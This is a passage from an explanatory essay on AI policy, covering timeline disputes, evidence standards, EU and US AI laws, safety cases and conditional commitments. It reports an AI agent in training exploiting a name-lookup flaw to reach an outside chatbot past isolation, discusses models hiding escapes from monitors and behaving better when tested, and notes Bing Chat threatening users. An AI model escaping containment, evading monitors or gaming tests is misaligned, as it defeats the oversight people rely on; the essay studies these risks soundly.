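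Despite these disputes, the two groups agreed on many policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out their shared positions. It calls for companies to disclose their safety measures, for independent audits and for stronger protection of whistleblowers. It also calls for governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for companies secretly using AI to make rapid improvements in AI. Both groups opposed letting AI systems control critical infrastructure or make important government decisions on their own. At the time, three *AI 2027* authors had median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

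Most of these measures are cheap, and several would produce information that Nora and Omar both want. But agreement in principle may not lead to action. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers.

The advisers could also agree on a conditional plan, in which the minister would now prepare the measure that costs 1 but put it into effect only if the test gives a warning. Nora prefers this to doing nothing, because a warning would raise her estimate above 5%. Omar would rather act immediately, but he also much prefers the plan to doing nothing. They would have to agree in advance on what counts as a warning, because agreeing will be much harder once one of them has something to lose from the answer.

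### Should plans assume that AI will arrive soon?

A worthwhile measure can still be designed around the wrong arrival date for transformative AI. Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for early arrival, because they have done so little, but that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take years, such as founding a research field, training specialists or building an organisation. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value.

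By 2035, he points out, other companies may lead the industry, the technology may have changed, and public opinion about AI may be very different. That is a reason to avoid policies that depend heavily on who is in charge today. It is also a reason for people who warn that transformative AI may arrive early to say clearly that it may not, so that the public doesn't dismiss the danger if the next few years are uneventful.

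One of Ord's readers agrees that timelines should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. This reader gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The reader also argues that early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are preparing for it, and that it is easier to plan for because the world would still resemble our own. Work aimed at early arrival, in this reader's view, usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes sooner.

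The last of these points may be the most important. Suppose AI has a one in five chance of arriving within five years, as Ord estimates, and a long-term project is worth 1 if AI arrives later and nothing if it arrives sooner. The project is worth 0.8 on average. To match it, a short-term project that is worth nothing if AI arrives later has to be worth 4 if AI arrives within five years. If the short-term project keeps half its value when AI arrives later, it only has to be worth about 1.3 if AI arrives sooner.

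A government that accepts Ord's broad timeline can still have good reason to start with urgent work, as long as that work stays useful. Officials who know how to test AI systems would be useful in both 2028 and 2040. An emergency rule written around the leading companies of 2026 might be useful for only a few years, so justifying it would take either a much higher probability of early arrival or a much larger effect if AI does arrive early.

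People who expect a long wait still have reason to start some work now. The AI Futures Project compares AI with antibiotic resistance and government debt, which would have been easier to limit if earlier generations had started sooner. The comparison is fair for slow work such as training experts, but weaker for detailed rules about systems that nobody has designed. If transformative AI is forty years away, most of those rules would have to be rewritten before anyone needed them.

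## Whom do current laws and company rules require to show what?

Governments have begun to write rules for AI before the argument about timelines is settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says they face an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly but evidence about its dangers appears slowly. Acting early may produce rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

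### Evidence before rules, or rules that produce evidence?

In 2024 the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, wrote that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks used to justify it should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can stop governments from ever getting the evidence.

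Casper and his co-authors base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules help people understand the risk.

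They list fifteen measures of this kind, such as registering the most advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and five partly in place. The United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because opponents could use the documents in court. If a company has good reasons not to look for a danger, the lack of a report is only weak evidence of safety.

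Casper and his co-authors are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and politicians now say similar things about AI. But the doctor was wrong because good evidence against tobacco already existed, and the similarity doesn't show that the same is true of AI. Casper and his co-authors also point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

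The two sides have since moved closer together. In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group made recommendations that were mostly similar to those in the list of fifteen. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, legally protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith, and make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices. They also warned that industries had used demands for evidence to justify inaction.

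The main remaining dispute is over how much evidence a substantive rule needs. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. This approach works fairly well for a chatbot that people can test today but badly for a system that nobody has built, so strictly requiring proof of marginal risk would in practice favour people with long timelines.

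Process rules are easier to justify because they usually take less work to follow. Casper and his co-authors treat registration as some extra paperwork, which is fair. An independent assessment of a large AI system takes much more work, and they say too little about that.

### What the laws require

None of the main AI laws requires anyone to show when transformative AI will arrive. Developers' duties depend mostly on how much computation they used for training and how much money they earn, both of which officials can measure now.

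The European Union's AI Act contains a presumption much like Whately's. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Training Grok 4 took about fifty times that much computation. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", but officials don't have to show that the model is dangerous before the law's duties for such models apply.

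A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter set written risk limits in advance and go ahead with a model only if they judge that it stays within them. Those who don't sign have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI.

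California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they don't have to show that their models are safe. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, though outsiders could read and criticize it.

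New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law replaces the prohibition with duties to publish and report, much like California's, and does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

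The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, is a petition with no legal force. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. If a government adopted it, developers would have to wait for both, and nobody would have to show that superintelligence was near or even dangerous.

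| Rule | What developers must show | To whom | Standard | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That they have tested the model, reduced systemic risks and reported serious incidents | European Commission | The duties in the Act | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict the model |
| EU code of practice | That risks are acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | Limits the developer set in advance | They can't use the code to show that they comply with the Act |
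| California's SB 53 | That they have a safety framework and follow it; serious incidents, usually within 15 days | The public and state officials | The developer's own framework | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, with incidents reported within 72 hours | The public and a new state office | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
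| Statement on Superintelligence (no legal force) | That superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and that the public wants it | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong support | The prohibition stays |

The penalties differ more than the duties. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the largest European fine would be $900 million, while the largest Californian penalty for a single violation would be $1 million. California's attorney general would also have to bring a case and prove the violation to collect that penalty. Developers therefore must produce information, but the state still has the burden of proving that they broke the law.

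Laws about released products can also miss the systems that matter most to people with short timelines, because a company might automate its own AI research with a model it never sells. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the European and Californian requirements, applies mainly to released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. California does require large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the public may not see them.

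### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. The developer has to write the argument, and can't just say that nobody has found a problem. A case for training an AI model might start from the claim that the model can't harm anyone outside the company during training. The developer could support this by claiming that the model has no access to the internet, that monitors would notice if it gained access, and that staff could then stop it. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can see which ones are weak.

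In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because a model's behaviour becomes more complex with each new level of ability, which makes it harder to argue about than an aircraft's.

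Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a news report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the checks OpenAI was introducing. After the training team finishes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a security hole that might invalidate the case, the company is supposed to start a plan for pausing every affected training run.

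OpenAI's policy of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, applies a burden of proof at each stage of a model's life. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company stops the training or withholds the release.

The required evidence changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating the model and watching it, because it thinks nobody can yet count on a model's own good behaviour to prevent harm. When staff use the model in their daily work, they give it access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then no longer helps much, so the case for safety has to rest more on tests of the model's behaviour. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also has outsiders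 test them.

One of these claims, that the agent couldn't reach the internet, had proved false that September. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how an AI agent in training found a flaw in the system that matches internet names with addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The claim that monitors would notice was true. The monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It now also has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

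The strength of a safety case with several layers depends on how independent those layers are. Suppose isolation has a 5% chance of failing, and monitoring has a 10% chance of missing an escape. If the two are independent, the chance that a model gets out unnoticed is 0.5%. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitoring would miss half of the models that escape, the chance rises to 2.5%.

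OpenAI also writes the argument, chooses the standard and decides whether the argument has met it. A committee of its foundation's board oversees these decisions, and the September guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the evidence. This is better than having no argument, but OpenAI still has a stake in the result it is judging.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a given action if certain evidence appears. For example, a company might promise to add specific safeguards before release if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Like the conditional plan for Nora and Omar, such a promise can suit both people who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones, which is why Bommasani's group recommends such rules.

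In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs such safeguards while still under development.

Someone still has to decide how sure the company must be that a model has reached a threshold. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported only preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. By then the company had paused some training for two weeks. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached that level. BISI reports that in 2025 large developers added safeguards to some models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.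 In both cases the companies acted on reasonable suspicion, a much lower standard than proof.

Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that the company was already improving its models about twice as fast as before.

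The best argument for letting a forecast count is that a company that waits to observe an acceleration may build its safeguards too late. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and the company can recognise an acceleration only three months after it starts. If it waits, it will spend the first year of the acceleration without the safeguard. A correct forecast a year ahead would let it have the safeguard ready in time. If a year without the safeguard would do five times as much damage as the safeguard costs, it is worth building early even if such forecasts are right only a quarter of the time.

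A rule that accepts either observation or expectation puts an uneven burden on sceptics. A forecast of fast progress can trigger precautions, but a forecast of slow progress can't cancel precautions that observation has triggered. As with Tim's ladder, that is fair if acting too late is much worse than acting too early.

Forecasts are also easier to skew than test results. A company that wants to avoid a duty can forecast less progress. A company that is selling shares may want to tell investors that its progress is about to accelerate, so the statement in Anthropic's filing could be both a warning and an advertisement. The law punishes misleading statements in such filings, which gives the company some reason to be careful, but readers can't tell from one sentence how the forecast was made.

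A forecast should probably be enough to trigger precautions that a company can later reverse, as long as it gives a probability and a date in advance so that outsiders can score it. It is a much weaker basis for relaxing a safeguard, because a company that removes one in expectation of slow progress will find out if it is wrong only after the safeguard is gone.

OpenAI has since proposed conditional commitments for the whole industry. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or include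 a penalty. The proposal places the burden of proof on labs, but no lab can fail to meet it until those details are settled.

### The case against burdens on developers

Safety work takes staff, computing power and time, and a company that does it alone may fall behind. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and use this to argue for shared rules. Casper and his co-authors answer the complaint about cost by saying that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the fifteen measures require. That is a good answer for those companies, but a start-up has made no such promises and can't spread the cost over billions in revenue. Large companies may even welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals more. California's revenue threshold deals with much of this problem, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

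Another objection is that heavy duties could end open research. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't monitor the copies or shut them down. A law requiring either would in effect ban open release. Many university researchers depend on open models because companies don't let them inspect closed ones. The EU therefore exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

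But open models can still be harmful. BISI reports that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Of 375 such tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. Many of these tools need far less computation than a large language model, so laws based on computation could miss them. Basing the duties on what a tool can do would make more sense, even though that is harder to measure.

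Developers can also object that they are being told to prove a negative, since no number of successful tests can prove that a model will never cause a disaster. If a model fails with probability q on each use, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can rule out failure rates above one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million tests. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's guidelines include such behaviour among the things staff should look for.

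This is a strong objection to any rule that demands certainty. It might apply to the Statement on Superintelligence, depending on what "broad scientific consensus" means. If scientists can't agree that superintelligence is controllable until they have studied one, the prohibition could never end. Its supporters can answer that nobody should build something so powerful if its safety can't be shown beforehand, but then they should argue openly for a permanent ban.

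The objection has little force against the laws now in effect. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a developer to prove that a disaster is impossible, and a safety case needs to show only that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Opponents of regulation also demand an impossible proof if they insist that officials show a system will do great harm before requiring anyone to test it, because only the tests could provide that evidence.
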